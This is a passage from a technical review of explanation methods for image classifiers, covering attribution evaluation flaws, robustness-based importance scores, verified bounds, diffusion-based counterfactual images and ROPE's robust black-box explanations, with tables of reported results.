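While testing Local Attribution, Zhu and colleagues found a flaw in the published evaluation code for BIG, AGI, MFABA and RISE. The code ranked the red, green and blue values of an image separately, although their attribution scores share one scale. The team therefore ran the tests twice, once with the values ranked separately and once with them ranked together. The results for a ResNet-50 follow.

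| Method | Insertion, separate ranking | Insertion, joint ranking | Deletion, separate ranking | Deletion, joint ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.145 | 0.058 | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.277 | 0.124 | 0.023 | 0.023 |
| BIG | 0.290 | 0.122 | 0.047 | 0.072 |
| MFABA | 0.320 | 0.146 | 0.055 | 0.083 |
| AGI | 0.501 | 0.415 | 0.051 | 0.062 |
| AttEXplore | 0.504 | 0.324 | 0.033 | 0.055 |
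| Local Attribution | 0.550 | 0.520 | 0.047 | 0.049 |

AGI and AttEXplore have almost the same insertion score with separate ranking, but AGI scores much higher with joint ranking. Across the four networks in the study, Local Attribution's insertion score is between 1% lower and 14% higher than AttEXplore's with separate ranking, and 23% to 65% higher with joint ranking. The choice of ranking, a detail of the scoring code, can therefore change the relative scores of two methods by more than the 13% gain that *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer* reports.

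Using deletion scores to judge attack-based attributions is also partly circular. An attack searches for changes that alter the network's prediction, and a map scores well on the deletion test when replacing the pixels it highlights has that same effect. A good score could therefore mean only that the network is easily disrupted at those pixels. Zhu and colleagues similarly warn in the AttEXplore++ paper that networks' vulnerability to adversarial changes can make deletion scores misleading.

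This circularity has not given attack-based methods an advantage. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad both have lower deletion scores than every attack-based method in the table. A black filler would also favour Integrated Gradients, since it matches that method's baseline.

Local Attribution gives more weight to insertion, on the grounds that the remaining pixels carry little information once the important ones are gone. But the insertion test starts from a blank picture, on which the network would not normally make the original prediction. The first part of the curve is therefore out of distribution by the paper's own definition, and the ranking of the top pixels matters most there.

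The comparisons are not independent, either. In each of these papers, the researchers tested their own method, and Zhiyu Zhu is the first author of the papers on MFABA, AttEXplore, AttEXplore++ and Local Attribution. A dataset with a planted signal, such as BlockMNIST, would allow a test that needs neither an attack nor a filler. BIG would be especially interesting to test this way because, on a standard network, the smallest successful attack might add strokes to the uninformative null block, and BIG would then give that block a score.

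## Measuring a feature's importance by attacking it

Insertion and deletion scores need a filler, and a pixel that already has the filler's colour cannot affect either score, however much the network relies on it. Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*, measure importance without a filler. They allow an attacker to change only some of the input features and look for the smallest change that alters the predicted class. A group of features matters if a small change to it is enough, or if holding it fixed forces the attacker to make a large change elsewhere.

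### Two robustness scores

For any set S of features, define

ε*(S) = smallest ‖δ‖ for which x + δ gets a different class, with δ = 0 outside S

If an explanation selects a set R of relevant features, ε*(R) should be low, and ε* for the remaining features should be high. Hsieh and colleagues measure δ in the l2 norm.

Suppose a linear classifier predicts its class by a margin of 10, and the two features have weights 3 and 4 in that margin.

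| Features the attacker may change | Calculation | Smallest l2 change |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 10 / 3 | 3.33 |
| x₂ | 10 / 4 | 2.5 |
| Both | 10 / √(3² + 4²) | 2 |

An explanation limited to one feature should select x₂. An attacker who changes x₂ alone needs a perturbation of 2.5, and holding x₂ fixed raises the perturbation the attacker needs to 3.33. In any linear model, ε*(S) is the margin divided by the l2 norm of the weights in S, so the best set of k features by either score contains the k largest absolute weights. The plain gradient gives the same ranking.

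Robustness scores do not use the feature's own value. In the earlier model F = 3x₁ − 0.5x₂ + 3 at (1, 8), an attacker must change x₁ by 0.67 or x₂ by 4 to bring F to 0, so the robustness scores favour x₁. Integrated Gradients from (0, 0) favoured x₂ because its value is far from zero.

Hsieh and colleagues call the selected features "loosely necessary and sufficient". In the example with the margin of 10, holding x₂ fixed guarantees the class only while x₁ changes by less than 3.33, whereas a strictly sufficient set would guarantee it for every value of x₁. The current value of x₂ is also not strictly necessary. Lowering it by 2.5 reduces the margin to zero, but raising x₁ by 1 at the same time would bring the margin back up to 3.

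### Searching for the best set

Computing ε* exactly is NP-hard for neural networks, so Hsieh and colleagues estimate it with projected gradient descent, resetting δ to zero outside S after every step. They also need to search over sets of features. A simple greedy search adds whichever feature improves the score most, then repeats. This fails when features interact. If the class changes only when two pixels both darken, an attacker who controls just one cannot change it, so neither looks important alone.

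Their main method, Greedy-AS, evaluates features in random company:

1. Start with an empty set.
2. Draw 5,000 random groups of unselected features, add each group to the set in turn, and compute the robustness score.
3. Fit a linear regression that predicts the score from the features in each group.
4. Add the features with the best coefficients, 5% of the total at a time, and repeat until the set is large enough.

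Each coefficient estimates a feature's average effect on the score across the groups. At the first step, this average effect is the Banzhaf value, which game theorists use to measure a voter's power in coalitions.

In the targeted version, the attack must make the network predict a chosen class, which helps explain why it originally predicted one class and not another. For a handwritten 7, the explanation of why the network didn't predict 9 highlights the empty area at the upper left, where an extra stroke would close the loop. The explanation of why it didn't predict 2 highlights the lower right, where a horizontal stroke would complete the 2.

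### Results on images and text

Hsieh and colleagues computed both scores for explanations covering 5% to 45% of the pixels and took the area under each score's curve. The table includes SHAP, which estimates a feature's average effect when different subsets of features are missing.

| Method | MNIST, selected features (lower is better) | MNIST, other features (higher is better) | ImageNet, selected features | ImageNet, other features |
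|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 91.7 | 88.0 | 45.5 | 27.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 92.0 | 86.0 | 46.3 | 26.0 |
| SHAP | 101.5 | 75.5 | 60.0 | 18.3 |
| Random ranking | 193.8 | 64.4 | 56.1 | 18.0 |
| Simple greedy search | 171.6 | 83.6 | 58.5 | 21.2 |
| Greedy-AS | 82.8 | 98.0 | 44.0 | 31.6 |

Greedy-AS does best on the scores it optimises, as expected. The plain gradient comes close, and the difference between the two on the selected ImageNet features was not statistically significant. Hsieh and colleagues suspect that the gradient benefits from having no baseline. Its ranking is also optimal in the linear case, which may be another reason it does well.

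Greedy-AS also did well on insertion and deletion, but the comparison depended heavily on the filler. On MNIST, Integrated Gradients, which used a black baseline, had an insertion score of 803 with a black filler and 207 with a white one. Greedy-AS scored 502 and 314, so changing the filler reversed their order.

Greedy-AS's explanations were unstable. On MNIST, a perturbation of size 0.1 could replace 61% of the pixels ranked in the top fifth, compared with 45% for the gradient and 85% for a random ranking. Hsieh and colleagues attribute this to the network's decision boundary, which Greedy-AS is meant to describe, and suggest using a more robust network or smoothing the explanation.

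They also explained a network that sorts questions from Yahoo! Answers into ten topics. Here the attacker changes the vectors that represent the words. A changed vector usually matches no word, so the score partly reflects how the network behaves on inputs that no sentence could produce.

In the user study, 30 people with a background in computer science marked the five to seven words in a sentence that were most relevant to its correct topic. Ten people marked each of the 30 sentences. Greedy-AS agreed best with the most frequently marked words, with a mean average precision of 0.76, compared with 0.71 for the gradient, 0.61 for Integrated Gradients and 0.25 for a random ranking. Participants judged which words indicated the topic, not which words the network used, so the study measured plausibility. The network classified only 71% of test sentences correctly, so its reasons may often differ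 from a person's.

### Reading importance from a single attack

Greedy-AS took 136 seconds to explain one ImageNet image. Rahnama and Tseng (2021), in *An Adversarial Approach for Explaining the Predictions of Deep Neural Networks*, use one attack per image and look at where it makes the largest changes:

1. Attack the image with projected gradient descent under an l2 budget.
2. Mark the pixel values with the most negative 15% and most positive 15% of changes.
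3. Divide the image into segments of similar colour and compute the share of marked values in each.
4. Show the segments with the largest shares.

This took 6.6 seconds on an ordinary processor, compared with 35 for a gradient-based version of SHAP.

To check the marked values, Rahnama and Tseng again attacked images on which the first attack had succeeded, this time changing only some of the values. Accuracy on ImageNet fell to 7% when they changed only the marked 30%, but stayed at 88% when they changed only the other 70%. The two groups clearly differ in how easily an attacker can exploit them, but the test used the same kind of attack that had selected the values. For a linear classifier, an l2 attack changes each feature in proportion to its weight, so the method again ranks features as the gradient does.

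The CIFAR-10 results also contain an anomaly. Attacking the middle 80% of the values left accuracy at 26%, but attacking the middle 90% left it at 50%. In principle, controlling more values can't make an attacker weaker, so either the attack failed on many images or one of the figures is wrong.

### EVA and verified bounds

An attack that finds a class-changing perturbation of length 3 proves that ε* is at most 3, but it could still be 2. If the attack finds nothing, the features may be unimportant, or the search may have missed a perturbation that changes the class. *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis* (Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2022) replaces the attack with formal verification. Its method, EVA, starts with the range of values each pixel may take and computes bounds on the units in each layer. The resulting bounds on the class scores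 hold for every perturbation within the budget.

EVA measures importance through the "adversarial overlap", the largest amount by which a perturbation can put another class ahead of the predicted one:

AO = max over δ and c′ of [ f_c′(x + δ) − f_c(x + δ) ]

Here c is the predicted class and c′ is any other class. A negative overlap means that no perturbation within the budget changes the prediction. The importance of a group of pixels is how much the overlap falls when those pixels stay fixed.

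In the linear example, an attacker with an l-infinity budget of 3 can reduce the margin of 10 by 9 through x₁ and by 12 through x₂. The total reduction of 21 exceeds the margin by 11, so the overlap is 11. Fixing x₁ reduces the overlap to 2, so x₁ has an importance of 9. Fixing x₂ reduces it to −1, so x₂ has an importance of 12. Because this overlap is negative, no attack on x₁ alone can succeed within the budget.

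For deep networks, EVA uses an upper bound on the overlap, which is the highest possible score of the other class minus the lowest possible score of the predicted class. These two extremes may require different perturbations. Suppose the dog score is x + 1 and the cat score is x, where x starts at 0 and can change by up to 1 in either direction. The dog score is always higher by 1, so x cannot affect the decision. But the cat score can reach 1 and the dog score can fall to 0, which gives an upper bound of 1. Fixing x at 0 lowers the bound to −1, so EVA assigns x an importance of 2. Each upper bound is guaranteed to hold, but the importance is the difference between two of them, so it can be too high or too low.

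Fel and colleagues prove that if the nearest adversarial example is unique, EVA ranks the features it changes ahead of all others. The proof uses the exact overlap. The result is also weak in practice, because the nearest adversarial example under an l2 or l-infinity norm often changes nearly every pixel.

The experiments divided each image into a 12 by 12 grid. On MNIST, EVA had an insertion score of 0.736, compared with 0.497 for Greedy-AS, and EVA was about 260 times as fast. Greedy-AS had the better robustness score for the selected features, at 0.061, compared with 0.069 for EVA and 0.071 for the plain gradient. However, Fel and colleagues point out that this score uses the same attack as Greedy-AS.

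Tighter bounds helped, but not consistently. On MNIST, the insertion score rose from 0.588 with the loosest verification method to 0.736 with the tightest combination of methods. An intermediate method scored slightly lower than the loosest, at 0.580, although its bounds were much tighter. Replacing verification with random sampling gave a score of 0.621 and took about 11 times as long. On CIFAR-10, the sampled version had a slightly better robustness score than EVA.

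Verification did not scale to ImageNet networks because most methods that give useful bounds require too much computation. Fel and colleagues therefore verified only the calculation from the network's penultimate layer to its output. For the earlier layers, which make up almost all of the network, they used random perturbations to estimate the range of each unit in the penultimate layer. Sampling can miss the extreme values, so this version gives no guarantee for the original image.

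### Small perturbations and missing features

Even an exact value of ε* would not show what happens when a feature is absent. The classifier that recognises wolves by the snow might still change its prediction if a faint pattern were added to the animal. The animal would then score as important, even though erasing it might leave the prediction unchanged. Hsieh and colleagues suspect that SHAP's good deletion score on ImageNet comes from such artefacts. They accept that Greedy-AS also selects the regions most vulnerable to attack, but argue that those regions look meaningful, which is an appeal to plausibility.

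He, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness*, object to perturbed inputs more generally, because they may not resemble the training data. On CIFAR-10, a detector flagged 10% of the original test images as out of distribution, and 64% after the researchers deleted the pixels that attributions ranked highest. Deleting random pixels often lowered the prediction more than deleting the top-ranked ones. The researchers extend the objection to Hsieh and colleagues' scores, but they measured the effects of deletion, which changes an image far more than a minimal attack does.

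An alternative, trend-based testing, checks whether an explanation changes in step with a known change in the model or the input. Two of its three tests use a backdoor, a pattern such as a small white square that the network learns to associate with a chosen class.

- **Evolving model with backdoor:** save copies of the network while it learns the backdoor, and check whether the highlighted share of the square rises with the probability of the chosen class.
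- **Partial trigger:** add between 10% and 100% of the square to an image, and make the same comparison.
- **Evolving model:** save copies during ordinary training, and check whether the explanation settles down as the loss does.

The score is the correlation between the two trends. In one partial-trigger example, it was 0.95 for Integrated Gradients and −0.88 for the plain gradient. Across the three tests on CIFAR-10, Integrated Gradients averaged 0.62 and occlusion 0.71.

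But correlation ignores scale, so an explanation whose coverage of the square rises from 1% to 5% can get the same score as one whose coverage rises from 10% to 50%. Some of the test inputs also differ from the training data, because the network learns the backdoor from complete squares but is tested on fragments. He and colleagues did not test Greedy-AS or EVA, so their results do not show how either would perform.

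### What verification can handle in 2025 and 2026

Recent work on verification mostly looks for a set of features that, when held fixed, guarantees the prediction however the other features change within a budget. This turns one of Hsieh and colleagues' scores into a yes-or-no test of whether ε* for the remaining features exceeds the budget.

Testing features one at a time can miss changes that alter the prediction only in combination. With an l-infinity budget of 2 in the linear example, changing x₁ reduces the margin of 10 by at most 6, and changing x₂ reduces it by at most 8. Neither change alone can flip the prediction, but together they can reduce the margin by 14, which is enough to flip it. Fixing either feature gives a valid explanation, so the correct explanation is not unique.

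*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) handles such interactions by bounding each pixel's worst possible contribution and releasing as many pixels as the margin can cover. It produced the first explanations of this kind for a residual network on CIFAR-10, where exact methods required too much computation. Its bounds are conservative, so the explanation can include unnecessary pixels.

Older methods usually check one feature at a time. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) found that the running time of one such method, VeriX, rose steeply as MNIST images grew from 10 by 10 to 50 by 50 pixels, even though the network had only two hidden layers of 50 units.

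De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, explained networks with hundreds of thousands of nonlinear units by allowing the verifier to leave some features undecided. They separate features the verifier has proved safe to vary from those for which it found a class-changing perturbation, and label the rest "unknown". For one MNIST digit and a network with about 230,000 ReLUs, the usual definition gave an explanation covering much of the image. The new definition identified a small group of pixels where changes would make the network classify the image as a different digit. The network came from research on training models that are easier to certify.

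ImageNet remains much harder. Boumazouza and colleagues cite earlier work in which only a few pixels could be proven safe to vary, even for robustly trained networks. A guaranteed explanation would then have to include almost the whole image.

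## Counterfactual images made from adversarial attacks

An attribution, even a verified one, selects features but does not show how they would have to change for the network to classify the input differently. A counterfactual explanation shows this with a similar, realistic input that the network puts in a different class. For a photograph of a horse, this input might be the same photograph with black and white stripes on the animal.

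An adversarial example solves nearly the same problem. Both start from

minimise over δ: ‖δ‖, such that x + δ gets the target class

but a counterfactual must also look like a real image. That extra condition can change the answer completely. Suppose a classifier computes F = x₁ + 10x₂ and predicts the positive class when F is above zero, and suppose x₂ stays between −0.01 and 0.01 in all real images. For the input (1, 0), the smallest class-changing perturbation has a length of 0.10 and consists almost entirely of lowering x₂ to −0.099, a value that no real image has. The nearest realistic input on the boundary is (0.1, −0.01), which is nine times as far away and differs mainly in x₁.

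A standard image classifier has many input directions like x₂, along which real photographs hardly vary but the class score changes quickly. An attack spreads its changes over these directions. The changes look like faint noise, so they alter the predicted class without showing a person anything useful.

### Attacking a robust classifier

The first solution was to attack a robust classifier instead. In the example, adversarial training with a budget of 0.1 would remove the weight on x₂, so an attack would have to change x₁. On photographs, a large enough attack on a robust classifier adds visible features of the target class. Santurkar and colleagues generated images this way in 2019. Boreiko and colleagues used the same idea to make counterfactuals in 2022, limiting the attack with an l1.5 norm, a compromise between the l1 norm, which favours changing few pixels, and the l2 norm.

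In *Are Neural Networks Robust to Gradient-Based Adversaries Also More Explainable?*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Senthilkumar (2024) measured how much robust training helps. Senthilkumar trained small networks with one hidden layer on either MNIST digits or tabular Californian housing data. For each dataset, one network had standard training and three had adversarial training, with l-infinity budgets of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.3.

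The counterfactual search followed the gradient towards the target class, with an added energy term that favours inputs typical of that class according to the network. In one version, the search stopped as soon as the target class had a probability above 50%. In the other, it continued until the gradient was close to zero or 1,000 steps had passed, which gives an example deep inside the class. The implausibility score is the average distance from the counterfactual to the 100 nearest real examples of the target class, so lower is better.

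| Dataset | Training | Accuracy | Implausibility at the boundary | Implausibility inside the class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Standard | 98.1% | 0.437 | 0.390 |
| MNIST | Budget 0.05 | 98.3% | 0.416 | 0.262 |
| MNIST | Budget 0.1 | 98.4% | 0.411 | 0.236 |
| MNIST | Budget 0.3 | 96.9% | 0.412 | 0.221 |
| Housing | Standard | 85.7% | 1.673 | 2.358 |
| Housing | Budget 0.05 | 84.0% | 1.390 | 2.632 |
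| Housing | Budget 0.1 | 81.0% | 1.224 | 2.884 |
| Housing | Budget 0.3 | 77.1% | 1.196 | 2.762 |

On digit images, adversarial training lowered the implausibility of counterfactuals by about 6% at the boundary and by up to 43% inside the class. On the housing data, it made counterfactuals more plausible at the boundary but less plausible inside the class. Senthilkumar suggests that adversarial training moved the typical example learned by the network away from the real data. The benefit may therefore be specific to images, where a small change to every feature leaves the content intact.

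This approach explains only robust classifiers, so it is little help with a standard classifier already in use.

### Attacking through a diffusion model

Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, found a way to keep the standard classifier. Their method, ACE, places a diffusion model in front of it. A diffusion model is a network trained to remove noise from images. Starting from pure noise, it can generate a new picture, and starting from a slightly noisy photograph, it restores something close to the original. The noisy version at step t is

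xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · noise

where ᾱₜ falls from 1 towards 0 as t grows. If ᾱₜ is 0.9, for example, the image keeps 95% of its strength and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32.

ACE works as follows.

1. Add a little noise to the image, typically 5 steps out of 50 for faces.
2. Remove the noise with the diffusion model.
3. Run the classifier on the filtered image and compute the loss for the target class, plus a penalty on the distance from the original image.
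4. Compute the gradient of this sum back through the classifier and all the denoising steps, and use it to take one step of projected gradient descent.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4, with new noise each time, for 50 rounds. The result is a draft.
6. Mark the areas where the draft differs most from the original, and enlarge them slightly.
7. Add noise to the draft and denoise it once more. At every denoising step, replace everything outside the marked areas with the original image at the same noise level.

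With F for the filter and y′ for the target class, the first five steps solve

minimise over x′: L(F(x′), y′) + λ · d(x′, x)

where d is the l1 or l2 distance. The attack has no fixed budget, so only this penalty keeps the draft close to the original. Fine adversarial patterns tend to disappear when the filter adds and removes noise, which pushes the attack towards larger changes that the diffusion model preserves. The last two steps undo side effects. When the target is a smile, for instance, the filter may also alter the person's hair.

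Jeanneret and colleagues tested ACE on two collections of celebrity faces (CelebA and the sharper CelebA-HQ), on street scenes for which a classifier decides whether a car should drive on or slow down, and on three pairs of ImageNet classes. They compared it mainly with DiME, their own earlier method, which guides a diffusion model with the classifier's gradient. Their main measures included the flip rate, which is the share of counterfactuals that the classifier assigns to the target class, and the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower when the generated images are more realistic.

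For smiles on CelebA, the l1 version of ACE had an FID of 1.27, compared with 3.17 for DiME. Its faces were also more similar to the originals, with a cosine similarity of 0.87 compared with 0.73 for DiME, as measured with a face-recognition network. ACE flipped at least 95% of predictions on faces and street scenes. On ImageNet, the flip rate ranged from 47% to 97%, depending on the classes and the distance penalty.

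FID favours methods that barely change the image, because most of the pixels still come from the real photograph. The researchers therefore also compared counterfactuals made from one half of the data with real images from the other half. This reduced ACE's advantage on CelebA-HQ smiles. Its FID was 3.2 against 18.1 in the standard comparison, and 20.2 against 27.7 in the split one.

### Guiding generation with a robust classifier

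*Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues, 2022) presents DVCE, a method that makes counterfactual images without an adversarial attack. DVCE adds noise to the photograph up to step 100 of 200 and then denoises it. At each denoising step, it nudges the image towards a higher probability of the target class and towards the original photograph. Both nudges have a fixed size relative to the image, so the same settings work for different photographs and classifiers.

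With a standard classifier, these nudges produced hardly any visible change. DVCE therefore adds a robust classifier as a helper. Let v be the standard classifier's gradient and w the helper's. If the angle between them is more than 30 degrees, DVCE moves w towards v until the angle is exactly 30 degrees. The new direction is

u = cos 30° · v/‖v‖ + sin 30° · w′/‖w′‖

where w′ is the part of w at right angles to v. Any direction less than 90 degrees from v raises the standard classifier's probability for the target class, at least for a small step. In u, the standard classifier contributes a component of 0.87 and the helper one of 0.5, or 75% and 25% of the squared length.

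The main comparison used a robust ImageNet classifier so that it could include the direct attack by Boreiko and colleagues. The third method was Blended Diffusion, a text-driven image editor that the researchers adapted for the comparison. In the user study, 20 machine-learning researchers judged 44 counterfactuals.

| Measure | DVCE | Attack on the robust classifier | Blended Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
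| Mean probability of the target class | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| FID | 17.6 | 25.6 | 27.9 |
| l2 distance from the original | 48 | 26 | 108 |
| Users saw meaningful features of the target class | 62% | 48% | 39% |
| Users found the image realistic | 35% | 25% | 52% |
| Users found the changes subtle but understandable | 45% | 51% | 31% |

Blended Diffusion did best on realism partly because it sometimes failed to add the target class. When used to turn a siamang into a gorilla, it produced a picture that 80% of users found realistic but only 20% found meaningful. The comparison also does not test the helper, because DVCE does not use one when the classifier is already robust.

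### Later methods

In *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion*, Luu, Le and colleagues (2025) object to the helper because it may hide what the classifier under study has learned. Their method, ECED, still uses an attack but limits it to one region from the start. It computes a class activation map for the original class and marks the pixels that score above 0.5. The attack then changes a compressed version of the image inside Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures from text. ECED sets the gradient to zero outside the marked region, so the attack needs more rounds and makes larger changes there. In a test on 100 images, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 made the region smaller and lowered the flip rate from 100% to 95%.

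*Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces CECAS, which also attacks through a diffusion model. It is designed to avoid changing spurious features, which correlate with a class but don't cause it. A separate network splits the classifier's internal features into causal and spurious ones, and an auxiliary classifier learns to predict the class from the spurious ones alone. During the attack, a penalty keeps the auxiliary classifier's output close to its output for the original image.

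*MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) guides the diffusion model with the classifier's gradient, as DiME does, instead of using an adversarial attack. Unlike DiME, it estimates the clean image in a single calculation at each step rather than running a full denoising process. At each step it also selects the 5% or 10% of pixels with the largest gradients, enlarges these areas slightly, and leaves the rest of the image unchanged. On CelebA smiles, this mask improved the FID from 15.94 to 0.71, and the method flipped every prediction with or without it.

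The table gives the flip rates and FIDs that each paper reports for its own method on the ImageNet pairs. The ACE results are for the l2 version. A sorrel is a chestnut horse.

| Method | Uses an attack | Zebra and sorrel | Cheetah and cougar | Egyptian and Persian cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE (2023) | Yes | 81% / 68 | 95% / 74 | 97% / 107 |
| ECED (April 2025) | Yes | 99% / 63 | 100% / 47 | 100% / 44 |
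| CECAS (July 2025) | Yes | 93% / 72 | 100% / 103 | 83% / 135 |
| MaskDiME (February 2026) | No | 100% / 33 | 100% / 37 | 100% / 36 |

Flip rates have clearly improved, but figures are not comparable across papers. For DVCE on zebras and sorrels, Luu and colleagues report an FID of 125, while Guo and colleagues list 33. When Qiao and colleagues ran ACE on CelebA-HQ, it flipped 78% of predictions for smiles and 63% for age, well below the 95% in the original paper.

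MaskDiME is also the fastest of the later methods. Luu and colleagues measured about 150 seconds per image for ECED, 184 for ACE and 52 for DVCE. MaskDiME is more than 30 times as fast as DiME, and Jeanneret and colleagues reported that ACE is 3.6 times as fast as DiME. These ratios suggest that MaskDiME is roughly eight times as fast as ACE, although the tests used different settings. MaskDiME needs about a tenth as much memory as ACE.

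### Details the classifier may not use

Each of these methods adds a second source of information about what the target class looks like. Suppose an age classifier relies only on grey hair. The attack turns the hair grey, and the diffusion model, which has learned that grey hair and wrinkles usually occur together, adds wrinkles. The picture becomes more realistic and the prediction flips, so the method gets excellent scores on both FID and flip rate. But a viewer would wrongly conclude that the classifier uses wrinkles. Neither metric can detect that the explanation has become less faithful to the classifier.

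The concern is most serious for DVCE's helper, the robust classifier. Luu and colleagues claim that the counterfactual depends primarily on this classifier when the two gradients point in very different directions. Measured by squared length, this is wrong, since the standard classifier still contributes 75%. But the standard classifier's gradient alone produces almost no visible change, so the robust classifier's 25% could cause most of the visible change while the other 75% flips the prediction.

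Augustin and colleagues varied the angle, and the results fit this suspicion. With angles of 15 degrees or less, where the helper contributes at most 7% of the squared length, the images often showed no features of the target class. All the images showed such features at 30 degrees or more. They chose 30 degrees to stay as close as possible to the classifier they wanted to explain.

Another result is more favourable to DVCE. Replacing the helper with another robust classifier changed the images no more than changing the random seed did. The choice among these helpers therefore mattered little, but all three had similar robust training on ImageNet and may have supplied the same features.

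Spurious features give stronger evidence that the helper does not simply impose its own features. Counterfactuals for "Granny Smith" apples contained written text when the robust classifier itself was under study, but not when it served as the helper for two standard classifiers. Augustin and colleagues also found that adding flowers without a bee raised the probability of "bee". In many of the training photographs for that class, the flowers are much larger than the insect.

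ECED replaces the helper with another outside source, a text prompt that gives Stable Diffusion the name of the target class. The diffusion model runs only 5 of its 50 denoising steps, which limits the prompt's influence. Running ECED with the prompt but without the attack would show how much influence remains. To check that the classifier uses the new details, Luu and colleagues computed activation maps for some counterfactuals, and the maps highlighted the changed features. But this check has the weaknesses of activation maps, and ECED had already used such a map to decide where to edit.

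ACE depends less on outside information about the target class, because its diffusion model receives neither a class name nor a robust gradient. But the attack can adapt to the denoising process that serves as its filter. Jeanneret and colleagues used a shortened version of this process during the attack. When they passed the drafts for smiles through the shortened process again, the classifier assigned 99.97% of them to the target class, compared with 93.4% after the full process. Some of the changes therefore worked only with the shortened process, for which the attack had optimised them.

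Some of ACE's least realistic edits are good evidence about the classifier. ACE painted the colours of traffic lights onto buildings to change a driving decision. A diffusion model trained on street scenes is unlikely to do this by itself, so the edit probably shows that the classifier responds to coloured lights wherever they appear.

CECAS is designed to remove edits of this kind. On CelebA, ACE sometimes made women look older by adding dark patches to their chins. Qiao and colleagues treat the patches as an artefact of the link between beards and age among the men in the data. But if the classifier does use beards as a sign of age, the patches are faithful, and CECAS hides the shortcut by removing them. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that a classifier may rely on spurious features, and their results suggest that this one does. The flip rate fell steadily as they strengthened the penalty,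 and they concluded that shortcuts had driven many of the successful flips. When they had GPT-4o, a language model that can judge images, score the counterfactuals, CECAS scored higher than ACE on seven of eight datasets. Those scores measure plausibility, so hiding the classifier's use of beards would raise them.

MaskDiME uses no helper or text prompt, but it computes its mask from the plain gradient, which can miss important pixels because of saturation. Guo and colleagues also warn that noisy gradients can misplace the mask on ImageNet, and that counterfactuals generally have no ground truth. A planted signal, as in BlockMNIST, would provide one.

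The most direct check so far used photographs instead of images generated with the diffusion model. After looking through ACE's counterfactuals for CelebA-HQ, Jeanneret and colleagues suspected that the classifier associated frowning with being old and high cheekbones with smiling. They photographed one person before and after a frown, with the same background, and the prediction changed from young to old. The classifier also labelled an unsmiling person with high cheekbones as smiling, and red make-up on the cheeks increased its confidence. These photographs confirm that the classifier responds to these features. However, they cover only a handful of cases, chosen after the researchers had looked through the counterfactuals, so they cannot show how often the classifier ignores an edit in a counterfactual.

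## Explainers trained against an adversary

Counterfactual images come from attacks on the classifier being explained. Researchers can also leave that classifier unchanged and train a second model, the explainer, against an adversary. Depending on the design, the adversary searches for inputs on which the explanation fails, evidence the explanation leaves out, or signs that the explanation is only a code.

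### Imitating a black box under the worst shift

One way to explain a model without access to its internals is to fit a simple model that gives the same answers, such as a logistic regression or a short set of rules that a person can read. The simple model's fidelity is the share of inputs on which it agrees with the original model.

High fidelity does not guarantee faithfulness. *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani, 2020) gives an example with two perfectly correlated features, x₁ and x₂. The black box predicts the positive class when x₂ is at least zero, and the explanation does so when x₁ is at least zero. The two agree on all the data but disagree on some inputs in a population where the features vary independently.

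Their method, ROPE, looks for the explanation g that best imitates the black box B under the worst shift in the data:

minimise over g: max over δ in Δ of the average of ℓ( g(x + δ), B(x + δ) )

Here ℓ measures the disagreement between the two models, and Δ is the set of permitted shifts. The same δ applies to every input, which makes the maximum hard to compute. ROPE therefore minimises an upper bound that lets the opponent choose a different δ for each input:

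minimise over g: the average of [ max over δ in Δ of ℓ( g(x + δ), B(x + δ) ) ]

Suppose a shift of +1 causes a disagreement only for Ann, and a shift of −1 only for Bob. Any single shift then causes an error rate of at most 50%, but the upper bound is 100%.

The upper bound has the same form as adversarial training, except that the black box relabels every shifted input, while an image used to attack a classifier keeps its correct label. The adversary can therefore increase the loss only where the explanation and the black box respond differently to the shift.

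The set Δ contains the shifts that satisfy

|δ₁| + … + |δₙ| ≤ s and |δᵢ| ≤ d for every feature i

This set stands in for shifts that change at most s features by at most d each, which matter because people often want to know what happens when a few features change. Those shifts form a non-convex set, which makes the optimisation harder. The substitute also allows small changes to many features. With s = 2, for example, the opponent can move ten features by 0.2 each. Lakkaraju and colleagues state that the substitute includes all the intended shifts, but this is true only if d is at most 1. With s = 1 and d = 2, moving one feature by 2 exceeds the substitute's limit of 1 on total change.

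A low worst-case error restricts which features the explanation can use. If the error is at most ε on average, a permitted change to any single feature alters the two models' outputs by amounts that differ by at most 2ε on average. The explanation based on x₁ fails this condition because changing x₂ alone changes only the black box's output.

For linear models, ROPE trains by gradient descent and approximates the loss as linear in the shift δ. Finding the worst shift is then a linear program, and the solution changes the features whose gradients are largest in absolute value, as far as the limits allow. For example, if the gradient is (3, −2, 0.5), the total limit s is 1.5 and the per-feature limit d is 1, the worst shift is (1, −0.5, 0). This approximation can miss harmful shifts when the black box returns only a class label, because the label is constant almost everywhere and the gradient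 doesn't show where it would change.

Each rule in a rule set pairs a condition, such as "age ≥ 45", with a class. Rule sets have no gradient, so ROPE draws random shifts and counts a rule as wrong for an input if the black box gives any shifted version of that input a different class. It then searches for a limited number of rules that cover many inputs with few errors.

To simplify the search, ROPE checks a rule's condition only at the original input, which can penalise a correct rule. If the black box labels exactly those aged 45 or over as high-risk, the rule "age ≥ 45 means high risk" is perfect, but ROPE counts it as wrong for a 45-year-old whose age is shifted to 44.

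### Fidelity on shifted data

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested ROPE on records of 31,000 defendants released on bail, 19,000 school students and 22,000 patients. Each dataset covered two places, such as two states. They built the explanations on data from one place and tested them on data from the other.
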